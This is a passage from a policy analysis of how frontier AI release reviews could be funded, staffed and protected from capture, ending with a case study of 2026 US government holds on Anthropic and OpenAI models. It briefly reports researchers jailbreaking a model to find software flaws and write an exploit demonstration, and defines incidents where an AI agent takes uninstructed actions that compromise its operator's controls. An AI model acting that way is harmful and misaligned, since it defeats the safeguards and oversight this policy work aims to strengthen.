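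The protection from lawsuits gives developers more reason to push for release. In the earlier example, the developer bore a tenth of the harm from a dangerous release and preferred to launch unless the chance of danger was above 9 per cent. If legal protection halved its share of the harm, that break-even point would rise to about 17 per cent, while the public's would remain at 1 per cent. The certifier would have to resist pressure from a client that could take its business elsewhere, so the scheme depends heavily on the government's willingness to withdraw a lenient certifier's authorisation.

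Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), an advocacy group, would start with government examiners. It would add accredited private verifiers only once their market was robust enough to resist capture, and the government would still make the final decision. Khan reaches a similar view based on the number of developers. Governments usually turn to private assessors when officials have too many cases to handle, as in the American scheme for checking the security of cloud services, but that reason hardly applies to about five frontier developers. The main remaining argument for private auditors is that they can pay higher salaries than a civil service.

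So far the states have been cautious. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, which compares frontier AI bills up to June 2026, finds that the strictest bills failed and that more modest ones, which mirror what companies already do, became law. Illinois's SB 315 is in the same group as California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, which OpenAI wants Congress to use as the foundation for a federal law. Anthropic supported all three as transparency measures. The pattern fits the theory that developers get the rules that burden them least, but legislators may also have copied existing practice because they knew it was workable.

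OpenAI wants the federal law to override state laws on the same risks. Anthropic would accept that only if the federal law were at least as strict as Anthropic's own framework. A company gains less from capturing one regulator when a second has its own powers, so overriding state laws could make capture more rewarding. Khan adds that Congress might override state laws years before the federal tests were ready.

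The table compares the forms as the law or their supporters describe them. The last column is a judgement about where a developer could most easily apply pressure.

| Form | Who decides | Power to block | Who appoints | Who pays | Easiest way to influence it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Federal agency (Amodei and Anthropic) | The agency, possibly through a court | Yes, for four kinds of risk | Not specified, but normally the president | Taxpayers for the agency, and developers or a common fund for evaluators | A lenient evaluator |
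| CAISI (OpenAI) | The developer | None | The administration | Congress for CAISI, and developers for annual audits | A budget too small to meet deadlines |
| Supervised standards body (Hassabis) | Developers at first, then the body | Only after the voluntary phase | Not specified | Mostly the industry | Seats on the board and a say in the tests |
| Standards Authority for Frontier AI | Not announced | None announced | Apparently the founding companies | Not announced, but presumably its members | A threat to leave |
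| Auditors with state recognition (California) | The developer, after an audit | Emergency shutdown, still only a proposal | The state registers auditors | Developers | The choice of auditor |
| Private certification (Ball) | The certifying body | None, but the developer can lose legal protection | The government authorises each body | Presumably developers | The choice of certifier |
| EU AI Office | The European Commission | It can restrict or withdraw a model | The Commission | The EU budget | Governments that want national champions |

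### Taxes, fees and clients

A review body can be funded by appropriations, which a legislature votes from general taxation, or by user fees, which the law obliges firms to pay to a public agency. Under a third option, the client model, the reviewed firm chooses the reviewer and pays it directly.

When the legislature funds the body through appropriations, developers do not pay for the review, but they can still lobby over the body's budget. In the third quarter of 2026, Nvidia, Anthropic and OpenAI together spent about $5.8 million on lobbying, more than half of what CAISI reportedly receives in a year. The legislature can also cut the budget to punish a decision it dislikes. User fees bring in more money and grow with the industry, but the agency may come to need the industry's agreement to renew them.

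#### What drug companies bought with their fees

In the early 1990s the FDA was short of reviewers, and new medicines often waited about two years for a decision. Under the Prescription Drug User Fee Act of 1992, companies pay fees that the agency uses to hire more reviewers. The fee for an application with clinical data is now more than $4 million, and fees cover roughly two-thirds of the FDA's spending on human drugs. A company pays the same whether or not the FDA approves its drug, so the fee gives a reviewer no direct reason to be lenient. The law also requires Congress to maintain a minimum level of public funding, which stops it from simply replacing taxes with fees.

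In return, the FDA committed to deadlines. It now aims to decide 90 per cent of standard applications within ten months and 90 per cent of urgent ones within six. For most new drugs, these periods begin after a 60-day initial check. Congress has to renew the programme every five years, and before each renewal the FDA negotiates its targets with the industry. The industry's money has the most influence in these negotiations, where companies help to decide how long reviewers have, though they do not buy individual approvals.

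In *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (2008), Daniel Carpenter, Evan Zucker and Jerry Avorn found that approvals bunched in the last two months before a deadline. Drugs approved in those months had 5.5 times the odds of a later withdrawal by the company for safety reasons, and 4.4 times the odds of a later warning of the most serious kind, compared with drugs approved at other times.

Both estimates were very imprecise because few drugs have such problems. For withdrawals, the true ratio could plausibly have been anywhere from 1.3 to 28. FDA staff disputed the data in a letter to the journal and argued that the link was not statistically reliable after corrections. In 2012, Carpenter and another group of colleagues analyzed revised data and again found more safety problems among drugs the agency had approved just before a deadline.

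The bunching is good evidence that deadlines affect when reviewers decide. The evidence that deadlines make decisions worse is weaker, since difficult drugs may take longer to review and also cause more trouble later. Faster reviews have benefits too. Tomas Philipson and colleagues estimated in 2008 that quicker access to medicines under the programme had saved between 140,000 and 310,000 years of life, and they put an extreme upper limit of about 56,000 on the years lost to drugs later withdrawn.

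When the FDA misses a deadline under this programme, the drug stays off the market while the review continues, and officials still seem to hurry. OpenAI's blueprint, by contrast, would let a model go on sale if CAISI missed its deadline, so a developer that paid CAISI for a fast review would gain from the agency's delays as well as from its speed.

#### Auditors who could not choose their clients

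The best evidence on what happens when firms pay their own auditors comes from pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat. Factories there had to hire private auditors to measure their emissions three times a year and report to the state regulator. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone and colleagues ran a two-year experiment with the regulator on 473 factories (*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013).

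1. They randomly chose about half of the factories for a new system, while the others continued to pick and pay their own auditors.
2. Under the new system, the researchers assigned an auditor to each factory at random.
3. A central fund paid the auditor a fixed fee, high enough to cover the cost of proper measurements.
4. Independent engineers repeated a random sample of the measurements soon after the auditor's visit.
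5. In the second year, auditors under the new system earned more if their readings matched the engineers' readings.

The old system had largely failed. Auditors reported that only 7 per cent of factories broke the limit for particulate pollution, but repeat measurements suggested that about 59 per cent did. A suspicious number of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit. Under the new system, auditors were about 80 per cent less likely to report falsely that a factory met the standard. Some auditors worked under both systems and were more truthful under the new one, so the change did not come from hiring more honest people. Factories, mainly the heaviest polluters, also reduced their emissions.

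Duflo and colleagues introduced the changes together, so their results do not show how much random assignment would have achieved without the repeat measurements. The experiment also relied on measuring chimney dust, which is simpler than testing a frontier model. An engineer can repeat the measurement and expect a similar result, whereas two good teams may elicit quite different abilities from the same model.

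The bargaining model described earlier still applies to auditors. In that model, a developer had to spend $4 or even $40 to give a reviewer a benefit worth $1, because such favours carry legal risks and other costs. Renewing an auditor's contract is legal and easy, so giving an auditor the same benefit costs the developer little more than $1.

Suppose four licensed evaluators can test a model. One would clear 80 per cent of dangerous models, and the other three would each clear 20 per cent. If developers choose, they will pick the lenient one, and 80 per cent of dangerous models will pass. Random assignment reduces this to 35 per cent. It also removes the lenient evaluator's commercial advantage, so the others have no reason to imitate it. Anthropic proposes something similar to prevent "evaluator shopping". Government agencies would rate evaluators on their rigour and could assign highly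 rated ones at random in the most serious cases.

#### Bond ratings before and after the switch

Credit rating agencies provide evidence from a richer industry. They originally sold their ratings to investors, then began charging the companies and governments that issued the bonds. Moody's switched in 1970 and Standard & Poor's in 1974, so for about four years issuers paid Moody's and investors paid Standard & Poor's to rate many of the same bonds.

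John Jiang, Mary Harris Stanford and Yuan Xie compared bond ratings from Moody's and Standard & Poor's in *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (2012). When only Moody's charged issuers, its ratings were higher on average. After Standard & Poor's started charging issuers too, its ratings rose and the difference disappeared. The increase was greater for bonds that were expected to bring in larger fees. A company that pays may also give the agency better information, which could justify some higher ratings but would not easily explain why ratings rose more when the expected fees were larger.

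The consequences became obvious in the financial crisis. According to the official US inquiry, Moody's gave its highest rating to nearly 45,000 mortgage-backed securities between 2000 and 2007, and later downgraded 83 per cent of those it had rated in 2006. Both payment by issuers and poor models of the housing market contributed to the inflated ratings. In 2010 the US Senate voted to create a board that would assign rating agencies to certain securities. The final law required a study instead, and issuers still choose their raters.

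The Council on Foreign Relations wants to avoid a similar arrangement for AI by dividing the costs. Only money from outside the industry would pay for the standards that define a safe model. Developers could pay for the testing tools and computing infrastructure that all evaluators would share, which are the most expensive part of the work. The tools would still need public scrutiny, since a testing program that developers paid for could be poor at eliciting dangerous abilities.

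### Evaluators who depend on access

Private organisations already test frontier models, and their funding differs. METR, a non-profit that measures how well AI agents carry out long tasks, relies on donations and says it does not take payment from developers for its evaluations, though it has accepted free model access and computing credits. Irregular, a company that tests models' hacking abilities, has raised venture capital and counts AI developers among its customers.

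Refusing developers' money makes METR more independent, but it still depends on them for access to their models. According to the Council on Foreign Relations, developers grant evaluators access at their own discretion, under confidentiality agreements and for one release at a time. An evaluator that criticises a developer too harshly may lose access to the next model. That could be worse than losing a fee for a small organisation whose reputation depends on testing the newest models. Rif Saurous, who works for METR, told a California Senate hearing in October 2026 that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with the laboratories, Jefferson Public Radio reported.

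Access agreements can also give the developer a say over what the public learns. METR disclosed in its 2025 report on GPT-5 that OpenAI's communications and legal staff had required review and approval of the text. A company may need to remove trade secrets or details that would help attackers, but if it can also block publication entirely, readers cannot know whether the evaluator left out an unwelcome finding. Anthropic's framework would let evaluators publish their concerns, including about how the developer had treated them, as long as they protected confidential information.

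Developers have begun to offer more access. In September 2026 Amodei called for outside evaluators with permanent access to check that developers follow their safety measures. Two months later, ten AI companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Mistral, signed a declaration in Paris committing them to allow some independent testing. Google and Meta did not sign, and BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* notes that it is unclear how anyone will enforce the declaration. Evaluators with permanent access would not have to fear being excluded from the next release, but a developer that grants access voluntarily can also end it. Evaluators need a legal right to test the model, including the version without safeguards, and the developer should not be able to choose which evaluators use that right.

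A common fund would be fairly easy to set up. A law could set each developer's contribution for five years according to its revenue, and an unfavourable review would not change the amount. Finding enough evaluators would be harder. Random assignment achieves little if only two organisations are qualified, and an organisation that tests two competitors' models in the same month may need a separate team for each.

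A government with a small testing staff could still repeat some measurements, as was done in Gujarat. If developers released 24 frontier models a year and officials repeated one evaluation in five, they would test about five models. At 160 person-days each, this would take roughly 800 person-days a year, the work of between three and four full-time testers. Officials should choose the models at random and tell the private evaluator about the repeat test only after it has submitted its report.

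## Writing the review procedure

Repeating a random sample of tests would catch some false reports, but a review body needs rules for the whole case, from the first notice that a model exists to the checks after its release. Lawyers have usually called an American agency independent if the president cannot dismiss its head at will, and the Supreme Court has now ruled that the president can. Barkow (2010) had already argued in *Insulating Agencies* that this protection gets too much attention. She lists other features that can protect an agency from capture: its source of funding, the qualifications for its senior posts, limits on officials' later jobs, its relations with other federal agencies and with the states, its ability to produce politically powerful information, and a place for public advocates inside it. She treats the Consumer Product Safety Commission, which had the traditional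 protections, as a clear example of their limits.

Barkow's argument is about agencies that face organised pressure from one side, and she notes that other designs may suit an agency caught between powerful interests. A release review can be in either position, because all developers want short deadlines but a competitor may lobby for a hold on a particular model. The rules therefore have to guard against both kinds of pressure.

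### The steps in order

These steps assume that the review body has the power to hold back a model. An advisory body could follow them too, but in step 6 it would make a recommendation instead of a decision.

1. The body publishes the threshold above which a model needs a review. Without one, officials could choose their targets and developers could not plan. The EU's threshold is 10²⁵ calculations in training, and an earlier American one was 10²⁶. De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, would use such a figure only as a first screen, since a developer can stay just below it or add new abilities through cheap further training. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) instead counts any general-purpose model that is no more than a year behind the best. That definition keeps up with the technology, but nobody knows before training how good rival models will be. The safest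 choice is probably a computing threshold plus a quick capability test for models that fall a little short of it.

2. The developer submits the model, a version without safeguards, its own test results and its release plans. Ball and Frazier (2026), in *Kicking the Tires*, doubt that existing law lets a president compel this, so a mandatory review would need a statute. The developer could also submit a safety case, a structured argument that the model is safe enough for a stated use. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes these as part of the company's own process. A page limit, with the raw data in an annex, prevents the developer from burying the important result. The clock starts when the body confirms that the submission is complete, and the body gets two working days to do that, so neither side can use missing documents to gain time.

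3. The body draws the testers at random from those without a conflict of interest. A developer then cannot cultivate the right person in advance, and a manager cannot pick a lenient one.

4. Before testing starts, the people who will make the decision write down what they need to know, such as which attackers to consider and how much computing power those attackers could afford. The testers choose the methods. Fixing the questions first makes it harder to change the standard once the results are in.

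5. The testers sign a technical finding that covers what the model did, how confident they are and what they could not test. Nobody else may edit it. A tester who disagrees signs a separate statement.

6. A panel decides, choosing from a fixed list of outcomes. De Mooy proposes five: release, release with conditions, limited release, a delay of fixed length to gather evidence, and restriction under a named legal power. The fixed list prevents an informal hold that nobody has to defend.

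7. The body publishes the outcome, the dates and a short statement of reasons on the day of the decision, before anyone can adjust the explanation to later events.

8. The developer can appeal to an authority that took no part in the decision. De Mooy would also entitle it to an explanation of the evidence and a specified way out of the restriction. Outsiders should be able to challenge a clearance, or the appeals will correct only one kind of error.

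9. The body reviews the model again after a substantial change, after a serious incident and at fixed intervals. Otherwise a clearance could outlast the version that the testers examined.

The deadline in step 6 needs a rule for when the panel misses it. De Mooy would let the developer release the model unless officials invoke a specific legal power and state their grounds. The American AI Security Act, which two House members introduced in November 2026, would also permit release if officials didn't finish within 30 days, plus a possible 30-day extension, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*. Release by default is tolerable for a model on the developer's own servers, because officials can still restrict it later. They can't recall published weights, so the developer should not publish weights until the panel decides, and should have the right to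 go straight to appeal if the panel is late.

Step 9 also needs a definition of an incident. In October 2026 three American agencies published one for AI agents. As the National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* explains, a "control incident" occurs when an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise its operator's controls, and a near-miss is an event that came close to being one. The agencies treat actions that an attacker prompts as instructed, so a criminal who used a jailbreak to attack a hospital would not cause a control incident, and the review body would need a separate trigger for misuse. The reporting deadline could follow the FRONTIER Act, a House bill that, Sexton notes, would give a private auditor 72 hours to report an imminent catastrophic risk to the Commerce Secretary.

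### Why the testers should not make the decision

In steps 5 and 6, specialist staff sign a finding that nobody can alter without leaving a record, and a generalist panel weighs it and decides whether to clear the model. In the earlier example, where a model broke into a test network in 6 of 20 attempts, the panel considers how well hospitals could defend themselves, what the public would lose from a delay, and whether giving defenders early access would be enough. It may clear the model despite the finding, but it has to do so openly.

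The idea draws heavily on proposals for rules on pollution and other scientific subjects. *A Place for Agency Expertise* recommends that an agency's scientists write separate reports, protected from political officials in the White House and in their own agency. Anyone could suggest a change, but the suggestion would go on the public record, and the White House would have to explain any technical change it wanted. In return, the scientists would submit their work to public comment and expert review, and the agency would seek political views when framing the questions and when choosing among the options.

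The EPA already does most of this when it sets air quality standards. It starts with a session to frame the questions, limits political appointees' involvement in the scientists' reports, and puts the reports through several rounds of public and scientific review. The main gap is in the record of what OIRA asked it to change. The EPA shows that a regulator can work this way, although nobody has compared its decisions with those of a similar agency without the separation. Its cycle for these standards is also about five years. A 30-day review has no time for public comment, so a second team of cleared specialists would have to check the finding instead.

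Some developers separate testing a model from deciding whether to release it, but keep both jobs in-house. Amazon's safety framework, as quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), requires the testing team to report dangerous results to senior leaders, who make the "go/no-go decision". One recipient is the head of the team that developed the model, and the paper found no clear mention of anyone whose job is to challenge management. At OpenAI, staff decisions may go to an internal advisory group, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board has oversight. At both companies, everyone involved works for or oversees an organisation that wants to release models.

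The main argument for two stages is that each group checks the other. Testers who dislike all risk cannot impose a hold by themselves, and a panel under pressure from a developer or minister cannot change a test result of "6 of 20" to "limited capability". The division also leaves a record for others to examine. When an American court finds an unexplained change in a rule, it usually sends the rule back to the agency, which may then have to invent a justification for a change that the White House made. Requiring whoever requests a change to sign it makes that person responsible for justifying it.

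The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) similarly criticises the current American arrangement, in which the director of the National Security Agency helps set the standard for which models the government examines and then decides which models meet it, so no outsider with the relevant expertise can catch a mistake. The article recommends using federally funded research centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, as independent assessors and leaving the final decision to government agencies. These centres do not depend on developers' money, but they depend on the departments that sponsor them.

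Dividing a review between testers and a panel leaves less time for testing. A 30-day review contains about 21 working days, so if the panel needs five of them, the testers lose nearly a quarter of their time. The division can also blur responsibility. After a bad release, the testers may say they warned the panel, while the panel says the warning was unclear. It would help to publish each panel member's vote and to require the panel to state whether it accepts the testers' finding.

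A more basic objection is that nobody can separate facts from policy so neatly. In the 1980s the US National Academy of Sciences tried to separate assessing risks from deciding what to do about them, but critics largely discredited the attempt because judgement enters at every stage. AI tests also require judgement, since even the computing limit depends on an assumption about how much an attacker would spend. *A Place for Agency Expertise* accepts this and claims only that separation works at particular moments, mainly when experts gather and assess the evidence. That limited separation is enough for a release review if the panel chooses the type of attacker in step 4 and the testers work out what such an attacker could do.

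The panel must also be able to question the finding, or the testers would in effect make the decision. It should be able to send them written questions, order another test or bring in a second team. The testers would answer in a signed supplement and leave the original finding unchanged.

### What each safeguard costs

The Gujarat experiment gives some support to random assignment, although it tested several changes at once. Random assignment stops a developer from choosing its reviewer, but the patent examiners' record suggests that the reviewer may still want a job with that developer. It can also waste skill. To avoid this, a body with only two experts in biological weapons has to draw from those two, which makes the result easy to guess.

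Rotation has fewer drawbacks if testers move between developers but stay in the same review body. For example, a tester who had worked on two of a company's models in a row could sit out the next one. The review team would lose some familiarity with that company's systems.

Recusal, which removes a reviewer with a personal stake from a case, is more complicated here than in a court because holding one company's release benefits its competitors. A tester with OpenAI shares has an interest in the review of an OpenAI model and also, less obviously, in the review of an Anthropic model. Requiring recruits to sell their shares would solve this, but shares in private companies can be hard to sell, and forcing recruits to give them up would put off many of the best candidates.

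Cooling-off periods, which delay a tester's move to a developer, are probably the most expensive safeguard. If a tester earns $180,000 and could earn $400,000 at a developer, a one-year ban costs that person $220,000 even if the review body keeps paying the salary, and candidates will consider this before applying. The body could limit the ban to developers whose models the tester had reviewed in the past year, but with random assignment the ban would still cover most developers. If 60 testers work in teams of eight to review 30 models a year, each tester reviews four. If the models come equally from five developers, each tester will review models from about three of the five on average. A six-month ban on full pay may be a fair compromise. At $90,000 per tester, it would cost the body $1.35 million a year if 15 testers left for developers.

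Rules on job moves matter because the pool of experts is small. The Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify* (2026), on how to carry out California's frontier AI law, credits 18 writers and advisers. By the time it appeared, one had moved to Anthropic, another to OpenAI and a third to a California state office. These moves were not improper, but a strict ban would have limited where people a review body might want to hire could work.

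A log of outside contacts takes a few minutes per entry and has to cover everyone who can influence the decision. William Reilly, a former head of the EPA, complained that his agency carefully recorded its contacts with industry while the same companies lobbied the White House without any record. He called that secrecy "a source of great mistrust and, potentially, of corruption". The log should therefore include calls to ministers' offices, and calls from competitors and advocacy groups. Logging may discourage a developer's employee from reporting a hidden hazard, so the body also needs a confidential channel whose entries only an inspector can read.

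Written reasons take time and give lawyers more to attack, which can make officials cautious in what they write. But written reasons also let outsiders look for patterns in decisions. *A Place for Agency Expertise* reports that the legal scholar David Driesen examined 25 rules that congressional auditors had studied and found that OIRA's changes weakened health or environmental protection in 24 and were neutral in the other. He could not have made that comparison without documents showing the changes. One page of reasons would be enough for an ordinary clearance, but a hold or a clearance against the testers' advice would need more.

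A funded opposing reviewer should argue against whichever outcome the panel leans toward, whether clearance or a hold, because a reviewer who always argued for holds would be useful to the developer's competitors. The book that Carpenter and Moss edited for the Tobin Project includes "devil's advocates" within agencies among its suggestions, and Barkow's public advocates are a related idea. There is little evidence that such roles change decisions, and colleagues may learn to ignore someone who objects to everything. The role is affordable, though, since five days on each of 30 models a year comes to 150 days, less than one full-time post.

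Reviewing decisions not to act means checking clearances and the models that the body chose not to examine. Outside petitions are one way to identify these decisions, but an industry that benefits from inaction will not file any, and the public may not know enough to do so. In *Agency Hygiene*, Bagley (2010) suggests an executive-branch body that looks for and documents capture on its own initiative. He proposed this in reply to Barkow because he thought her approach to rebuilding captured agencies might be politically infeasible. Such a body could re-examine a random tenth of clearances each year, but it would take specialists away from new models, and it would be a weak check on politicisation if its head answered to the president. Auditors who report to the legislature would be better placed to look for politicisation.

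### How many specialists this takes

The assumptions in this calculation are invented, though the team size matches the earlier example. Suppose developers release 30 frontier models a year and each review lasts 30 calendar days. The average number of open reviews is then 30 × 30 / 365, or about 2.5. Eight specialists stay with each model throughout its review because they also have to answer the panel's questions.

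| What the body allows for | Assumption | Specialists needed |
|---|---|---|
| Average workload only | 2.5 open reviews, eight people each | 20 |
| Peaks | Five open reviews at once | 40 |
| Leave and training | Each person is available on 230 of 260 working days | 46 |
| Recusal | One in five cannot work on any frontier model | 58 |

If launches came at random, more than five reviews would be open about 4 per cent of the time, or two weeks a year. Real launches probably cluster, because companies respond to one another, so the body also needs a rule for which model waits.

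The last row uses a strict recusal rule, under which a stake in one developer excludes a tester from every frontier review. If a stake excluded testers only from reviews of that developer's models, 46 specialists would usually be enough, about 12 fewer than under the strict rule. At an assumed $300,000 each, including overheads, the 58 specialists needed under the strict rule would cost $17.4 million a year, more than either reported figure for the whole budget of the Commerce Department's centre.

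A shorter review needs fewer people. Ball and Frazier suggest a voluntary testing period of two or three weeks. With three weeks, the average number of open reviews falls to 1.7, and four teams would be enough about 97 per cent of the time. One fewer team of eight would be needed, but the testers would have 30 per cent less time for each model.

### What can stay secret

A review body can publish its rules while keeping its test methods from developers and attackers. De Mooy points to export controls, under which the US government has for decades published technical thresholds, such as key lengths for encryption and performance figures for computer hardware, while classifying its assessment methods. Companies could work out whether the controls applied to them without learning how officials assessed a product.

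The review body can publish the threshold, deadlines, possible outcomes, panel members' names and conflict-of-interest rules from the start, and the outcome with a short reason after each decision. The full finding would go to the developer, the appeal authority and a few legislators with security clearance. De Mooy also wants annual figures on the number, length and results of reviews. She writes that classification should not cover "the existence, duration, or outcome of the process itself". Delaying the announcement of a hold by a few days seems reasonable if it would draw attention to a flaw that hospitals were still repairing.

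Secrecy about the rules can also harm competition. *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (CBS News, 2026) reports that the White House completed its framework for testing frontier models in August 2026 but had not published it by September. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reports that large companies had read the framework, while open-source developers had mostly been left out. Companies that know the rules can prepare for them during training, while a newcomer may not learn them until it has a finished model and a launch date.

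The same applies to early access. De Mooy writes that about 100 organisations could use restricted models in the summer of 2026, and that the government had published no criteria for choosing them. The Federation of American Scientists wants the National Institute of Standards and Technology to publish criteria based on what an organisation does. A hospital network or water company could then see whether it qualified without a contact in the White House.

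Officials may also ignore a duty to publish. De Mooy suggests that a missed report should lead to a notice to Congress or an inspector general, and that repeated failures should force the legislature to decide whether to renew the scheme.

### Ten questions for an outsider

Anyone can try to answer these questions about a review body from its published rules, budget, contact log and decisions. If these records do not contain the answer to a question, it is safest to assume the worse answer.

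1. Could a developer tell from the published threshold, before it finishes training, whether its model will need a review?
2. When does the clock start, how long does it run, and what happens to the model if the body misses the deadline?
3. Who pays for the review, and could the payer cut the money after an unwelcome decision?
4. How many specialists can test models, and how many reviews were open in the busiest month?
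5. Do different people sign the technical finding and make the release decision?
6. Do the rules require a signed record of every change that anyone requests to the finding?
7. Where did the senior reviewers work before, and where did those who left go?
8. Does the contact log cover competitors, advocacy groups and politicians' offices as well as the developer?
9. Did the body publish an outcome, a date and a reason for every model it reviewed, including those it cleared against the testers' advice?
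10. Can outsiders challenge a clearance as easily as a developer can challenge a hold, and has either ever won?

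## Judging a working arrangement: the American reviews of 2026

In the summer of 2026 the American government forced Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5 and Mythos 5 three days after their launch, and persuaded OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to about 20 customers for almost two weeks. Officials were still writing the rules for reviewing frontier models, so some of the arrangement's faults may be temporary. But improvised arrangements often last, and the ten questions apply to them as well as to finished ones.

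### An order with a classified threshold

President Trump signed *Executive Order 14409* (Federal Register, 2026) on 2 June, twelve days after he called off the signing of an earlier draft. It gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the government's cybersecurity agency 60 days to develop a classified way of measuring how well models can hack, and a threshold above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model". They had the same 60 days to design a voluntary framework with developers. Under the framework, a developer can ask whether its model is covered, give the government access, and help officials choose the "trusted partners" that will receive the model early.

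The director of the NSA decides which models are covered. The Commerce Department is only consulted, through the institute that houses CAISI, and the order doesn't mention CAISI. The 30 days of access come before the model is released to the trusted partners, and that release may happen weeks before the public launch. The threshold concerns only cyber abilities, so a model that could help someone make a biological weapon but was poor at hacking would fall outside the scheme. The order provides no new money, and like most executive orders it gives nobody a right to enforce it in court.

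Officials finished the framework by the 1 August deadline. Three days later the White House went through it with companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Nvidia, according to Nolan's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026). Several had not seen the details before that day, Semafor reported in *White House silent on public release of its AI framework*. Companies that were not invited still knew nothing about it. In *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026), Axios could not establish whether foreign governments might qualify as trusted partners.

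The order classifies the benchmark and the threshold, but not the framework. A White House official told Axios that unclassified status "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone" (*White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors*, 2026). This secrecy may reduce participation. Semafor's *White House’s AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns* (2026) reports that some in the industry worried that companies left out of the briefing would not volunteer for a review they knew so little about.

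### The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. They are the same underlying model, but Fable 5 has strong safeguards and was open to the public, while Mythos 5 has fewer and went only to selected partners for defending networks. At 5.21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, the company received a letter from the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, requiring a licence before any foreign national could use either model, even a foreign employee in its own offices. Since Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, it switched both models off for everyone.

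Freifeld reported for Reuters that Lutnick's stated reason was the risk that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern would obtain the models. Anthropic complained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the letter gave no details and that officials had offered only verbal evidence of a jailbreak.

The evidence turned out to involve a report by Amazon researchers, who had got past Fable 5's safeguards and had it identify several software flaws. In one case, it also wrote code demonstrating how to exploit a flaw. In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic says that less capable models could find the same flaws, and that every model it tested, including several of its own older models and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could produce the same demonstration.

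If that is correct, the case for a suspension was much weaker than a reader might assume from the word "jailbreak". In the earlier example, a dangerous model did 99 units of harm and a needless hold did 1 unit, so a hold was right whenever the chance of danger exceeded 1 per cent. Suppose attackers could do nine-tenths of that harm with other models anyway. Holding this one would then prevent only 9.9 units, and a hold would be right only if the chance of danger exceeded about 9 per cent. Withdrawing a model from hundreds of millions of people also does more harm than delaying its launch, which raises the threshold further.

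Anthropic, which had an interest in this account, adds that CAISI's researchers tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. By then CAISI had reportedly been told to stop publishing its evaluations, so the public knows the reviewers' views mainly through the company they were reviewing.

#### Who took the decision, and with what authority

In July Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export control bureau, answered questions about the letter before a House committee. S&P Global (2026) reports that no other department had formally reviewed the decision. The departments of State, Defense and Energy normally examine applications for export licences, but Kessler said that their agreement was unnecessary for an "is-informed" letter, which notifies one company that it needs a licence. When a member of Congress asked about a Wall Street Journal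 report that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, had raised concerns with the White House beforehand, Kessler would neither confirm nor deny it, but said that the decision "wasn't based on a phone call". Asked whether his bureau had done its own analysis, he replied that CAISI was the part of the department that assessed models. His reply leaves open whether CAISI recommended a suspension or was consulted at all.

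The legal basis is doubtful. *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, in the Harvard Law Review, explains that Lutnick relied partly on a regulation about military intelligence users from a short list of countries, yet restricted nearly all foreigners. It is also unclear whether he was restricting an export. People who use Fable 5 receive answers to their questions but not the model's weights, and the bureau has traditionally treated cloud computing as a service outside its rules.

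Commerce could reply that a foreign laboratory can copy many of a model's abilities by training another model on its answers to an enormous number of questions. The essay finds this unconvincing because, when someone in the United States shares software with a foreigner, the rules treat sharing readable source code as an export but exempt the compiled version, even though a skilled engineer can sometimes reconstruct the source from it. A lawsuit filed on 23 June challenges the order on similar grounds. On 18 June, the Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026) had asked whether the department had followed the same statute's consultation and public notice procedure.

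#### The return

Anthropic and the government talked almost daily. On 26 June Lutnick found that appropriate safeguards were in place and allowed a list of approved organisations to use Mythos 5 again (Axios, *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos*, 2026). He lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) counts 18 days, ending with Lutnick's letter, while De Mooy counts 19, ending with Fable 5's return to users.

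Anthropic had meanwhile trained a new filter that blocks Amazon's technique in over 99 per cent of cases. The filter also blocks more harmless programming requests than before, a small but daily inconvenience for users. Frenkel and Swanson reported that Anthropic had agreed to look proactively for security risks and to work with the government on standards for later models. Anthropic's own list of commitments includes earlier government access, staff to work alongside the evaluators, and "a significant compute allocation" for government testing.

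Lutnick's hold was sensible in one respect, because he could easily reverse it and an emergency can justify acting before investigating. But the licence requirement applied "until further notice", according to Bloomberg's *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). A suspension that expired after seven days unless officials produced written evidence would have dealt with the same emergency.

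### GPT-5.6 and its approved customers

The government intervened before OpenAI launched its model. On 26 June, the day of Mythos 5's partial return, OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) announced a limited preview of its new series. The company had shown officials its plans beforehand and was starting small at their request, according to a passage quoted in Constellation Research's *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 in limited preview pending US goverment sign off*. The Next Web's *OpenAI releases its most powerful AI model to just 20 partners* (2026) reported that about 20 partners got access and that the government approved each by name. OpenAI told Fortune (2026) that it sent names and the government gave feedback.

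The request reportedly followed concerns at the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director and Office of Science and Technology Policy. Officials wanted intelligence agencies to have time to find threats before hostile governments could use the model. TechSpot's *OpenAI GPT-5.6 gets staggered release* (2026) relays this account and notes that the criteria for approving customers were unclear. CAISI ran further tests while OpenAI's engineers stayed in Washington to answer questions. On 7 July a source told Axios that the administration had given the company a green light, and the public launch followed on 9 July.

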